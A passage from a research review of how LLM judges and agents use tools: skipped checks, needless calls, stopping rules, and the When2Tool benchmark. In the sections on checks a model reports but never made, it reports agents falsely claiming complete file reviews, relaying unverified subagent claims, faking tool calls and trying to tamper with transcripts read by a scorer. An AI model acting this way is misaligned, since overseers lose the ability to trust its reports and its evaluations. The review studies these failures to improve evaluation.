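Both models gained about 13 points on average, but GPT-5 mini's gains ranged from 1.8 points on databases to 31.2 on slides. This is likely because the trajectory of a database task already shows the commands the agent ran, while a list of clicks gives little information about how a finished slide looks.

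The average also counts all seven rows equally, although office tasks make up only a fifth of the trajectories. Weighting each row by its number of trajectories lowers GPT-5 mini's gain to about 9.5 points and leaves DeepSeek's near 14. GPT-5 mini's 95% confidence intervals with and without tools overlap on wide search, files and databases, so those gains are less certain than its gains on office tasks.

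F1 understates the benefit of tools on databases. With tools, GPT-5 mini wrongly accepted 34.6% of failed attempts, down from 45.9%, and wrongly rejected 29.1% of successful ones, up from 26.2%. Its balanced accuracy therefore rose by roughly four points, from about 64% to 68%, while its F1 rose by less than two.

In tests by Shi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro without tools averaged 75.1, ahead of GPT-5 mini with tools. This contradicts their conclusion that their tool-using judges consistently beat the best judges without tools. Gemini led by 5 to 9 points on search, files and databases, roughly tied on slides and Word, and trailed by almost 8 points on Excel. DeepSeek with tools beat Gemini's average by about two points. An operator with a weak judge may gain as much from a stronger model as from tools, depending on the task.

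Tools didn't help in every setup either. Shi and colleagues tested four more models on wide search, files and slides, and tools raised 11 of the 12 scores. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lost about seven points on files. They also rebuilt the judge with ReAct, a method that makes the model write out its reasoning before each action. On wide search, GPT-5 mini then scored 51.1 with tools, below its 60.8 without them.

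These results also come from tasks chosen to need outside evidence. You et al. compared five agentic judges on benchmarks that mostly measure preferences and found uneven gains. The category of agentic judges includes some without external tools.

### More turns and more reasoning

The judge's turn limit also affects its accuracy, because a judge that must stop after one or two turns can inspect little even with tools. Shi and colleagues varied DeepSeek-V3.2's limit from 1 to 32 turns on files and the three office programs. Scores rose with the limit, and most of the improvement came from relaxing the tightest limits. Long inspections helped more on Word and slides than on the others.

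More reasoning didn't consistently improve scores. GPT-5 mini averaged 72.4 at its low reasoning setting, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 77.3 without its thinking mode and 77.1 with it. Reasoning can help a judge decide where to look and how to interpret a result, but the judge still has to open a file to learn what it contains.

### A judge that chooses when to search

*AJ-Bench* mostly tests whether an agent completed its task. But a model can write working code from faulty reasoning, and judging that reasoning often requires knowing how a library or programming interface behaves. *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 732 chains of reasoning that models produced for coding tasks.

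The judge, VERA, runs on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It can search the web for any technical claim it judges to need checking, and it then scores the reasoning from 1 to 10. A second call to the model lowers the score if the reasoning ignored an ambiguity in the task.

Li and colleagues then removed the search step. The table shows the probability that a correct chain scores higher than an incorrect one, so random scoring would give 0.5. The plain judge is the same GPT-4o-mini with a simple scoring prompt.

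| | Chains | Plain judge | VERA without search | VERA with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 230 | 0.543 | 0.647 | 0.691 |
| Fixing issues in repositories | 111 | 0.511 | 0.481 | 0.640 |
| Summarising code | 139 | 0.496 | 0.631 | 0.709 |
| Finding bugs | 252 | 0.527 | 0.672 | 0.718 |

Search helped on all four sets. It helped most on repository issues, where VERA did no better than chance without it, but that estimate is rough because only 21 of those 111 chains were correct. Evidence verification, which Li and colleagues call the dominant driver of VERA's improvement, did contribute more than the ambiguity correction, which added little. But on three of the four sets, VERA without search already achieved more than half of the full system's gain over the plain judge, presumably because of its more detailed instructions.

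This experiment is more relevant to skipped checks because the full judge decides for itself when to search. But removing the tool only measures how much its searches helped, and can't identify claims that the judge should have looked up but didn't.

### How often judges leave a tool unused

Very little published work directly measures how often judges skip an available check. The nearest figures come from *AJ-Bench*, in which Shi and colleagues sorted DeepSeek-V3.2's wrong verdicts into four categories by cause: making no tool call or omitting a needed one, calling the wrong tool, misreading a result, and reasoning badly from correct evidence. The table gives the share in the first category.

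| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Deep search | 4% | 1% |
| Wide search | 12% | 11% |
| Files | 4.9% | negligible |
| Databases | 6.1% | 26.7% |
| Slides | 22.2% | 14.3% |
| Word | negligible | negligible |
| Excel | 20.0% | negligible |

Missing calls were always a minority of errors. Misread results were usually the largest category, at 30% to 83% of errors. Some of the percentages rest on only a few cases. For slides with thinking off, the figures are consistent with two missing calls among nine errors. For files, they are consistent with two missing calls among 41 errors, or two wrong verdicts in 129 trajectories.

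These figures cover only wrong verdicts, so they don't show how often judges skip checks overall. The judges may also have had unusually explicit instructions. In the film-release example from *AJ-Bench*, the judge follows a numbered procedure that includes a step for verifying evidence. A judge with a looser prompt might check less.

The categories are also imprecise. Shi and colleagues give an example of a failure to call tools in which the judge did make the decisive check. An agent had to rename a file to answer.html. The judge looked for the file, found that it didn't exist, and wrote that the agent hadn't created it. The system then recorded a pass, perhaps because the judge ran out of room before its final verdict, or because the program that extracts verdicts read the wrong text.

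One example classified as a misread result looks more like an incomplete check. The agent had to fix a bug in a neural network's code, where one layer expected the wrong number of inputs. The judge read the whole file but focused on an irrelevant change by the agent and never examined that layer's dimensions. If other cases resemble this one, the analysis undercounts incomplete checks.

*AgentV-RL* (2026) reports tool-call counts for a trained verifier of mathematical answers. One part of the verifier works forward from the problem to the answer, another works backward from the answer, and both can run Python. The forward part averaged 0.9 tool calls per pass and the backward part 0.7, though each took more than five rounds of reasoning. Since a pass can't contain a fraction of a call, roughly 10% or more of the forward passes and 30% or more of the backward ones must have run no code. Verifiers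 therefore do give verdicts without running anything, but these counts don't show that doing so was wrong, because many steps in a proof need no calculation.

Logs could also come from code-reviewing agents. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), Charoenwet and colleagues analysed recorded sessions of reviewing agents that work in a terminal, and found large differences in how much they explored and validated. These differences don't measure a skip rate either, since some code needs less checking.

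There is more evidence about agents checking their own work. *Soei* (2026) examined 893 episodes from everyday use in which a coding agent changed code. In 25.1% of them, the agent handed control back without any independent check after its last edit. Correcting for remaining errors in the program that classified the episodes lowers this to 23.4%. An early version of the program had given 42.1% because it missed many real checks. The agents also marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing, 57.8% of them without a check in between.

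Coding agents have different incentives from judges, and someone else may test their work later. Cheng and colleagues' calculator results have a similar limitation, because computing an answer differs from assessing one. A proper measurement would let a judge choose whether to check, then make it run the checks it skipped and count how many verdicts they would have corrected.

### Checks that stop too soon

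A judge can use a tool and still reach a verdict on too little evidence. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a judge picked out the important steps of an agent's work, read the matching screenshots, and could retrieve more if needed. It agreed with human annotators on 95 of 120 tasks, while a fixed program that inspected the software's final state agreed on 113. Some of the judge's errors may have come from looking at too few screenshots, but others came from the lack of a better tool, because a screenshot shows only part of a terminal's contents. The comparison doesn't show how many errors came from each cause.

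*Diffs Are Cheap* shows more clearly how an ordinary check can miss a fault. A coding agent was adding a setting to FastAPI, a Python framework for web services. The setting could be on, off or unspecified, and when unspecified it was supposed to take its value from an outer setting. After a repair, the agent's 11 targeted tests all passed. A reviewing agent then nested one group of web addresses inside another, with the outer setting on and the inner one unspecified. A request failed because the code had silently changed "unspecified" to "off".

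Some reviewers had lists of questions drawn from the coding agent's earlier failures, each suggesting a test to run. Of 51 review comments that explained why a program failed its task, reviewers with these lists recovered an average of 40.4%, against 22.9% for reviewers who started with only the code changes. All the reviewers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The lists gave them extra information as well as a reason to look harder, so deeper checking alone doesn't explain the difference. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer with working tools may fail because it hasn't identified which test to run.

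*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found a related problem in coding agents. It tested ten models on chains of 20 requests for the same software and examined what they did before submitting their work. The agents tended to test what they had written instead of what the user had asked for, and treated a pass as proof that they had finished. By the last request, the models passed that request's tests in 84–94% of the chains that reached a final state. Yet 29–55% of those chains had a failing test from an earlier request or from the original software. A judge that ran only the newest tests would accept many of them.

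### Checks that a model reports but never made

Models don't reliably report what they checked, so an operator can't reliably detect skipped checks by asking the judge. The best evidence comes from agents that review files, which is close to judging, although the files weren't the work of another model under evaluation. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five review tasks. One task, deciding whether a payments service was ready for release, is much like giving an accept/reject verdict.

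Every set of files fit within the models' context windows, so the agents could have read everything. The researchers used tool logs to find which files each agent had opened, and counted a file as covered if the agent saw at least one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. The combined share of incomplete runs with either problem ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

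Smyth and colleagues planted defects in each set of files. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full, but only 1.8% of the rest. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review had gaps.

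These rates probably overstate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. The researchers made the file sets large and scattered the evidence because simpler sets didn't reliably produce false claims. They also designed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made its results look worse.

A report can also appear to include a check that was never run. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of tool use, warns its judges that some models write text that looks like a tool call but never runs, and tells them to rely only on a separate record of executed calls. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes earlier studies of developers' conversations and reported incidents, which found fabricated evidence and claims of actions that were never performed.

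Judges can also repeat false claims made by others. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic as acknowledging that Claude Opus 5 can relay claims from its subagents (agents it delegates work to) without verifying them. They also describe an incident in which AI agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and tried to tamper with those transcripts. The evaluation group METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. A judge that reads such a transcript needs an independent record of which tool calls ran.

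### Why a judge might not check

Overconfidence is the simplest explanation, since a judge that overestimates its accuracy will expect little benefit from a check. The coding agents in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* fit this pattern in one respect, since they concluded that their work was complete because it passed their own narrow tests. But none of these studies measured a judge's confidence just before it skipped a check. The *AJ-Bench* error analysis gives no clear sign that longer reasoning fixes the problem. With thinking on, the share of errors from missing calls fell on Excel but rose on databases, and both changes rest on few cases.

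A fluent or familiar answer might also make a check seem unnecessary. Li and colleagues studied 1,069 wrong assessments by three older methods for judging reasoning. When a method erred because it failed to ground its assessment in evidence, it had accepted bad reasoning in 85.4% of cases, which they attribute to the reasoning's plausibility. Plausibility may explain these verdicts, but the methods couldn't retrieve evidence, so the study can't show whether it makes a judge less likely to search. To test that, researchers would need to vary how polished an answer is while keeping its content the same, and count the judge's tool calls.

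The third proposed cause is pressure to save calls, which some operators apply deliberately. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), the prompt instructs the judge to finish as early as the evidence allows because "each extra turn costs real money". It also requires the judge to cite verified evidence for every criterion it awards, and the judge may rely on the agent's reply alone only when the criterion concerns the text of that reply. A prompt with only the first instruction would encourage the judge to stop early but would not require evidence for its verdict.

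Training may create similar pressure without any such prompt. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if a grader can't tell finished work from a convincing report of it, training will reward the report, which takes far less effort. They didn't test this, but they cite OpenAI's explanation that its o3 model made false claims about its own actions partly because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. If this is right, judges that skip checks during training help produce models that skip them later.

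In a further experiment that bears on workload, six Claude and GPT models had to either delegate parts of the review to subagents or do everything themselves, across 1,200 runs. Delegation increased the share of runs in which the agents opened every file, though not significantly for GPT-5.6-terra. So the same model would open at least some of the unread files when the work was divided differently. The agents didn't become more honest as coverage improved. When delegated reviews were still incomplete, they failed to disclose the gap in 83–100% of runs, depending on the model.

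## Tool calls that add nothing

Researchers have rarely counted judges' needless tool calls, so most of the evidence comes from models solving problems. These models call tools for sums they can do unaided, call tools that can't help, and keep returning to a source after it stops being useful.

### Calls for what the model already knows

Qian and colleagues counted redundant tool calls by two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on GSM8K, a standard test of school math word problems. Each model attempted every question without tools and again with optional tools. The overuse rate, meaning the share of all questions that a model could answer alone but called a tool for anyway, was 66.2% for Llama and 30.3% for Mistral. Mistral's rate was lower partly because it could answer far fewer questions alone. Dividing each rate by the model's accuracy without tools (82.3% and 50.6%) suggests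 that Llama called a tool on about 80% of the questions it could already answer, and Mistral on about 60%.

They also tested two agent systems built on GPT models, XAgent and AgentGPT, on 50 questions that needed no tools. Despite instructions to use tools only when necessary, XAgent used them 44 times, mostly to save files, and AgentGPT ran code 16 times. AgentGPT once called its code-writing tool after already producing the answer. The agents took about ten times as long as GPT alone.

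To reduce needless calls, they trained models on worked examples that mix steps that need a tool with steps that don't. GPT-4o broke each training question into steps, marked which ones needed a tool, and wrote a reason for each decision. Five Llama and Mistral models trained on these examples made 24% fewer calls on average and scored 37% higher than the best baseline. Much of the 37% gain came from a task in which the model must ask a user for missing details, where four of the five models made more calls after training. In mathematics, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 5.5.

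The clearest sign of waste is that training cut Llama's calls on GSM8K, which was not in the training data, from 2.53 to 0.76 per question, while accuracy barely moved (83.2% to 83.4%). But Llama's overuse rate on GSM8K was still 37.8%, and on a harder mathematics test the rate hardly changed. Even after training, models ran code for calculations as simple as 30 × 40 / 2, and the stated reason was to be sure.

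### What tools cost on easy questions

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng and colleagues ran a larger test on GSM8K with 16 models. Each model first answered every question eight times without tools. A question counted as simple for a model if the model got it right at least half the time, and as complex otherwise. Each model then answered the questions again with optional access to a Python interpreter.

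On simple questions, the models made an average of 0.93 tool calls. This average gives equal weight to three groups: frontier models (0.53 calls), other open models (0.86), and models trained with reinforcement learning to use tools (1.42). Averages also varied widely within groups, from 0.09 calls for GLM-4.6 to 3.09 for ReTool-32B, a model trained to solve problems with code. On complex questions, the three group averages were only slightly higher, at 0.58, 0.93 and 1.57, so needing a tool had little effect on how often the models called one.

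Tools lowered the frontier models' average accuracy on simple questions from 93.2% to 86.4% and raised it on complex ones from 16.4% to 46.0%. The runs used to sort questions into simple and complex were apparently reused as the tool-free baseline, which probably exaggerates the fall and would exaggerate the rise too. For example, a model might get a question right exactly half the time, with or without the tool. About 64% of the time, it would be right on at least four of its eight sorting attempts, and the question would count as simple, with an average recorded accuracy of 61%. Otherwise the question would count as complex, with an average of 31%. Because the model would still average 50% with the tool, the tool would seem to lower accuracy by 11 points on simple questions and raise it by 19 on complex ones.

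Recombining the two groups cancels this effect. The table does so, using the group sizes and scores that Zeng and colleagues report.

| | Simple / complex questions | All questions, no tool | All questions, tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,260 / 59 | 95.3% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,123 / 196 | 85.2% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,276 / 43 | 96.3% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,137 / 182 | 85.5% | 76.0% |
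| GLM-4.6 | 1,205 / 114 | 89.2% | 87.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 360 / 959 | 36.4% | 69.7% |

Five of the six models did worse overall with the tool, by 2 to 10 points, so sorting can't explain the whole fall. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the exception, but its tool-free score looks too low, since Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller and older model, got about 92% of the same questions right without tools. Something probably went wrong in Claude's tool-free runs, perhaps in how the scoring program read its answers. Excluding Claude, the average fall on simple questions is 8.5 points and the average rise on complex ones is 26.

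Sorting alone could have produced GPT-5.2's improvement from 11.2% to 17.0%, which is small and based on only 59 complex questions. Gemini's improvement from 11.9% to 62.9% is far too large for sorting to explain. Sorting the questions with four of the runs and taking the baseline from the other four would have avoided this problem.

It is also unclear whether the calls themselves caused the fall. GPT-5.2 made only 0.10 calls per simple question but lost 4.3 points. If calls caused the whole loss, more than 40% of the runs that contained one would have had to turn from right to wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 made nearly ten times as many calls and lost only slightly more. Having a tool available may do some of the harm, as *When Tools Get in the Way* found with tools that models mostly did not use. On 60 competition problems, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the ones that were simple for it fell from 99.8% to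 52.3%. A drop that large may reflect a problem with how the experiment connected the tool to the model.

### Misjudged knowledge and free calls

The first of Zeng and colleagues' two explanations for overuse is that models misjudge what they know. To measure knowledge more finely, the researchers had models answer each question 1,024 times without tools and grouped the questions by the share of right answers. With so many samples, the measured share is rarely off by more than about three percentage points, so chance errors in the grouping are no longer a concern.

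Tool calls didn't become rarer on questions the model knew more about. Qwen3-8B made 2.2 calls per question even where it was right more than 90% of the time without tools. (It had made only 0.56 calls per simple question in the first experiment, so the two set-ups must have differed somehow.) Tools helped it most where it was right 20–40% of the time without them, and began to lower its accuracy where it was right around 80% of the time. Yet Qwen3-8B, like Gemini 3 Pro, often made no call on the questions it knew least about, which it got right less than 20% of the time. Zeng and colleagues suspect that in these cases the model wrongly believes it has already solved the problem.

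But they inferred these beliefs from the models' behavior and didn't ask the models how confident they were. A model that always ran code out of habit, whatever it believed, would produce much the same pattern. Whether models have usable internal signals of when they need a tool is a separate question.

To test the explanation, they trained two models on pairs of correct answers to the same question, one with at most one tool call and the other with many, to make answers with fewer calls more likely. ReTool-32B's calls fell by 82.8%, and its accuracy improved on all three test sets, rising from 87.3% to 94.2% on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B's calls fell by 22.7%. Its accuracy rose by 3.5 points on GSM8K and 6.6 on the 2025 competition problems but fell by 10 on the 2024 ones, leaving its average across the three sets unchanged. The training worked well as a remedy for ReTool-32B, but it is weak evidence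 about the cause, because training a model toward answers with fewer calls should reduce its calls whatever made them so frequent.

The second explanation is that reinforcement learning for tool use usually rewards only a correct final answer and doesn't penalize calls. Zeng and colleagues point out that even a tiny improvement in accuracy then justifies a call. This explains calls that help very little, but not calls that make answers worse, because a reward for correctness alone should discourage those.

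Training Qwen2.5-7B with such a reward raised its calls on competition problems from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. Some of the extra calls were probably useful, since its accuracy on the 2024 problems rose from 10.4% to 40.0%. Further training used a reward that deducted 0.05 for each call in a correct answer, up to 16 calls. A correct answer with 16 calls still scored 0.2 and a wrong answer scored −1, so the model could never raise its score by making fewer calls if that led to a wrong answer.

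With a penalty on tool calls, the average number of calls across the three test sets fell from 5.1 to 1.7 for the 7B model and from 2.8 to 1.1 for a 32B model. Accuracy fell by only 1.1 points for the 7B model and rose by 0.9 points for the 32B model, so most of the lost calls had contributed little. But the 7B model lost about four points on the 2024 competition problems, so the penalty may have removed some useful calls as well.

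### Calls that cannot help

Zeng and colleagues measured irrelevant calls using part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. In this part, none of the available tools is relevant to the request, so the model should not call any. The leading models called a tool anyway in 19.8% of cases, and open models did so in 37.5%. These rates may overstate how often models make irrelevant calls in ordinary use, where at least one tool usually fits the task.

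Some questions are of a kind that a search tool can normally answer, but no search can answer them. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. One unanswerable question is who won the 2030 football World Cup, and another is what the capital of Georgia is, with no indication of whether the user means the country or the American state. A model should respond to these questions by saying that the answer is unknown or asking what the user means.

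With search, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues report these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, relative to the starting values. More than half of the drop on unanswerable questions comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose share fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models' shares fell by about 2.5 points on average.

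They measured cost in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes:

$$\text{tokens per correct response} = \frac{\text{tokens written} + 0.25 \times \text{tokens read} + 500 \times \text{searches}}{\text{correct responses}}$$

Half the questions in the test were unanswerable, and declining to answer those counted as correct. Search doubled the measured cost, from 382 to 765, but raised the overall share of correct responses by only about three percentage points. This poor return depends on the mix of questions, and few real workloads are half unanswerable.

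A judge faces a similar problem when the evidence doesn't settle a claim. This experiment tested only models answering questions, but if extra searching also makes judges less willing to say the evidence is inconclusive, they will give confident verdicts on unsettled claims.

### Repeated calls and when to stop

Models sometimes repeat a tool call without changing it. In one example from Qian and colleagues, a model searches for "current richest person", finds several names, and runs the same search again. In another, a program fails because it never imported a function it needs, and the model resubmits it without adding the import. Qian and colleagues' training reduced repeated searches, but the trained models still sometimes ignored error messages.

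More often, a model varies its calls but gains less and less from them. When Xie and colleagues raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions improved most with the first search and peaked at around seven, while the cost per correct response kept rising.

Stopping at the first useless result would also be a mistake, because a better query might succeed. Suppose that a quarter of sources are broken and always return useless results, while working sources do so 40% of the time, independently for each query. The chance that a source is broken is then 45% after one useless result, 84% after three in a row, and 97% after five. A sensible searcher would therefore become more likely to stop with each consecutive useless result.

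*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested whether agents keep calling a tool after judging its results useless. The agents answered questions by searching small collections of ten paragraphs, two of which held the needed facts, and could take up to eight actions. The researchers controlled when the search tool failed, and a failed search returned a paragraph from a different question's collection. In some runs the tool never recovered. In others it recovered after one, two or three failures, so giving up at once was also a poor policy. After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy whether the result was useful or useless. The original agent never saw this question, so being asked couldn't affect what it did next.

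The models judged a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. But after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents answered no more than 7% of questions, and on the rest they kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 made five such judgements in a row on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

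An agent that simply stops after a fixed number of steps could look as if it were responding to evidence, because runs of useless results get longer with time. The researchers therefore compared agents at the same step:

$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all results judged useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{last judged useless, an earlier one useful})$$

The difference is positive for an agent that stops because useless results have accumulated, and zero for one that stops based only on how long it has been running. For the four open models, it was between −0.11 and −0.02. An agent that found something useful earlier has a good reason to answer, so a negative value isn't necessarily a fault. In a further analysis that separated the two influences, each additional useless result lowered the three smaller models' chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points.

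Overconfidence in the search tool doesn't fully explain this behavior either, because Llama-3.1-8B answered immediately at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favored doing so.

The original prompt didn't mention the limit on actions or say that unanswered questions counted as wrong, so endless searching might have seemed reasonable. When the researchers added both facts, the smaller models mostly answered on their last action, and when the limit was doubled from 8 to 16, their answers moved to the sixteenth action. Telling agents to stop after five useless results worked only partly, and only for some models. Showing three of the smaller models a running count of the results they had judged useless didn't make them stop in response to it. Without being told when to stop, only Claude Sonnet 5 stopped partly based on the evidence, and it still ran out of actions on 45% of the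 questions where it had judged five results in a row useless.

Taking the decision to stop searching away from the agent did work. After the agent judged five consecutive results useless, the surrounding program disabled searching and left answering as the only action. Average success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 points for all five models in the main comparison.

The researchers also tried this rule on fact verification, which is much closer to judging. Three models classified each of 292 claims as supported or refuted by evidence. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. The first four columns average over all patterns of tool failure, and the last two cover only the tool that never recovered.

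| | Unaided | Told the limit | Forced stop | Both | Broken tool, unaided | Broken tool, forced stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6 | 71.9 | 69.5 | 78.3 | 12.7 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1 | 68.6 | 75.2 | 77.7 | 0.7 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 84.7 | 82.6 | 87.7 | 5.1 | 65.8 |

The forced stop added 13 to 20 points on average, but much of this gain came simply from getting the agents to give a verdict. An unanswered claim counted as wrong, while a random guess would be right half the time. With the broken tool, Qwen2.5-7B did no better than chance even after the forced stop. The other two models did better, so their parametric knowledge must have contributed something. Telling agents the limit produced similar gains, although they then used nearly all their actions before answering.

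The rule adds three to five model calls per question because the agent has to judge each result. If each of these calls counted as much as a search, the rule would do worse than simply stating the limit. A program that looks for phrases such as "this doesn't help" in the agent's written reasoning avoids most of this overhead, and it worked about as well for three of the four models tested. The right threshold also depends on how tools fail. When the researchers made the source recover only after five failures, the rule stopped the agent slightly too early and lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate by about 21 points.

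### How extra output can harm a verdict

A needless tool call wastes money and can make the judge's verdict worse. Its output gives the judge more text to process and may include irrelevant material, and the judge may rely on it too much.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested the second and third of these effects on judges. Their main judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for errors in answers that other models had written from source documents. Seeing the right source raised the share of human-marked errors it found from 65% to 91%, by the more generous of two scoring methods. Adding ten irrelevant documents around the source reduced this gain by 2 to 5 points. A judge would thus still benefit from fetching the source with irrelevant documents, but would do better to keep only the relevant part. The most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the benchmark's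 full-source recall.

Misplaced trust did more damage. Giving the judge a plausible but wrong document of the same length as the source raised false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 (with no document) to 20.9. Both figures are high partly because Kumar and colleagues pooled complaints from repeated runs. Correct material could also mislead the judge. When it checked news summaries against the original article, it wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. Adding a good human-written summary raised this to 70%, apparently because the judge objected to true statements that the human-written summary had left out. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge compared the two summaries because this was easier than finding the relevant passage in the article, but they didn't test this.

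Irrelevant material doesn't always distract judges. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, had 13 models decide whether user requests were safe. To understand the 194 requests in one set, a judge had to know slang or events from after July 2024. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term improved F1 by 0.06 on average, while an explanation meant for a different request caused no notable drop. A stray sentence or two is much easier to ignore than ten documents, which may account for the difference. The judges also tended to keep their verdicts when the context or the safety rules conflicted with what they had learned in training. A judge that ignores irrelevant material for that reason may also ignore a decisive tool result.

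The effect of length alone remains untested. Zeng and colleagues blame the extra text for their models' lower accuracy on simple questions, but they didn't test the same amount of harmless text for comparison. Kumar and colleagues' experiment used ten documents that added both length and irrelevant content, so it can't separate their effects. The same study found that giving judges the source helped little with summaries of long documents, raising balanced accuracy from 68.9% to 70.0%. That is consistent with a problem of length, though long documents differ from short ones in other ways too.

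In all these tests on judges, the researchers supplied the extra material. A judge that chose to run a search might rely on the result more because it answers the judge's own query, or less because the judge can account for how vague that query was.

### From solvers to judges

The failure to stop calling tools is probably the finding that applies best to judges, because developers build judges on the same kinds of models and the pattern appeared again when the task was to rule on a claim. The rates of overuse apply much less well, because they depend on the questions, the prompt and the tool, and school arithmetic is unusually easy for current models.

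Solver studies may also overstate how often a judge's tool calls are redundant. They count a call as redundant if the model could have solved the problem alone, but a judge sees someone else's answer first and can be misled by it, as GPT-4 was in the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. For a judge in that position, running the calculation is not redundant, even if the same model could have solved the problem without it.

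A judge that searches would need a stopping rule based on the quality of the evidence, like the forced stop in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, because its verdict can stay the same through any number of useless results. According to You and colleagues, some judging systems already let a program decide when to stop. One of them, CollabEval, has several models discuss a case and ends the discussion when they agree or their verdicts stop changing. A searching judge would also need the option to report that it had found no usable evidence and pass the case to a person. The agent in the fact-verification test didn't have that option and had to choose between "supports" and "refutes" after five useless results.

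## Whether models can tell when they need a tool

A model that skips a needed check or makes a needless call may lack accurate information about what it can do alone, or it may have that information and fail to act on it. An operator must get missing information some other way, for example by testing the model repeatedly without tools, but may only need a way to use information the model already has.

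*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called When2Tool to test whether models can tell when they need a tool. The results support the claim that researchers can often predict from a model's internal activity whether it will fail without a tool. The paper draws a stronger conclusion than this, that models have the information and don't act on it. The models tested were solving problems, not judging answers.

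### The When2Tool benchmark

When2Tool has 18 environments, each a type of task with its own simulated tools. They cover three reasons for needing a tool:

- **The task is too large to compute.** A model can add 20 and 20 but can't reliably multiply numbers in the billions.
- **The model doesn't know the answer.** It knows the capital of France, but it can't know the date of a treaty that the researchers invented.
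- **The steps are too long to trace.** It can predict the output of `print(2+3)` but may lose track of a program that loops dozens of times.

Fifteen environments have stand-alone tasks and three have chains of three dependent steps. Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. Without tools, the six models tested (four Qwen3 models from 2025 and two Llama models from 2024) solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium and 15.5% of the hard.

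A task labeled "easy" may still be hard for a given model. Sun and colleagues cite Qwen3-1.7B's 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks as overuse, but that model solved only 37% of easy tasks without tools, so it needed many of those calls. Llama-3.3-70B is a better example of overuse because it made 1,482 calls on the same 750 tasks, although it could solve about three-quarters of easy tasks without tools.

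The researchers tried five prompts. One made tool use mandatory, one gave no instruction (the default), one allowed tools "only if necessary", one called them expensive and asked the model to use them sparingly, and one forbade them.

### What "use sparingly" removes

Allowing tools only if necessary changed little, cutting an average of 0.06 calls per task. Asking for sparing use cut 0.46, but accuracy fell too. Sun and colleagues measure this trade-off as

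$$\text{accuracy cost per saved call} = \frac{\text{fall in accuracy (percentage points)}}{\text{fall in calls per task}}.$$

The result is the number of correct answers lost for every 100 calls avoided, which the paper reports as a negative number. On the 2,250 stand-alone test tasks, the sparing prompt cut Qwen3-4B's calls from 2,118 to 484, or 0.726 fewer per task. Its accuracy fell by 18.5 points, so it lost 18.5 / 0.726, or about 25, correct answers per 100 calls avoided. The loss was 17 on easy tasks, 24 on medium ones and 42 on hard ones.

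The prompt makes every call seem less worthwhile, but it doesn't indicate which tasks need one. A model that weighed each call's benefits against its drawbacks would drop the least useful calls first. These models cut more calls from easy tasks (0.55 per task) than from hard ones (0.35). But they could solve few of the hard tasks without tools, so each call cut there was more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

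The averages hide a large difference between models. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the default prompt.

| | Use sparingly | Use sparingly, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −18.0 | −15.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | −18.5 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | −16.3 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.8 | −6.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.0 | −43.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.1 | −29.0 |

The three smaller Qwen models account for almost all of the average loss. Qwen3-32B made 20% fewer calls and lost less than a point of accuracy, and both Llama models became slightly more accurate with over a fifth fewer calls. The sparing prompt is therefore risky for some models and harmless or useful for others, so an operator would have to test it on the model they use.

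### Reasoning before acting

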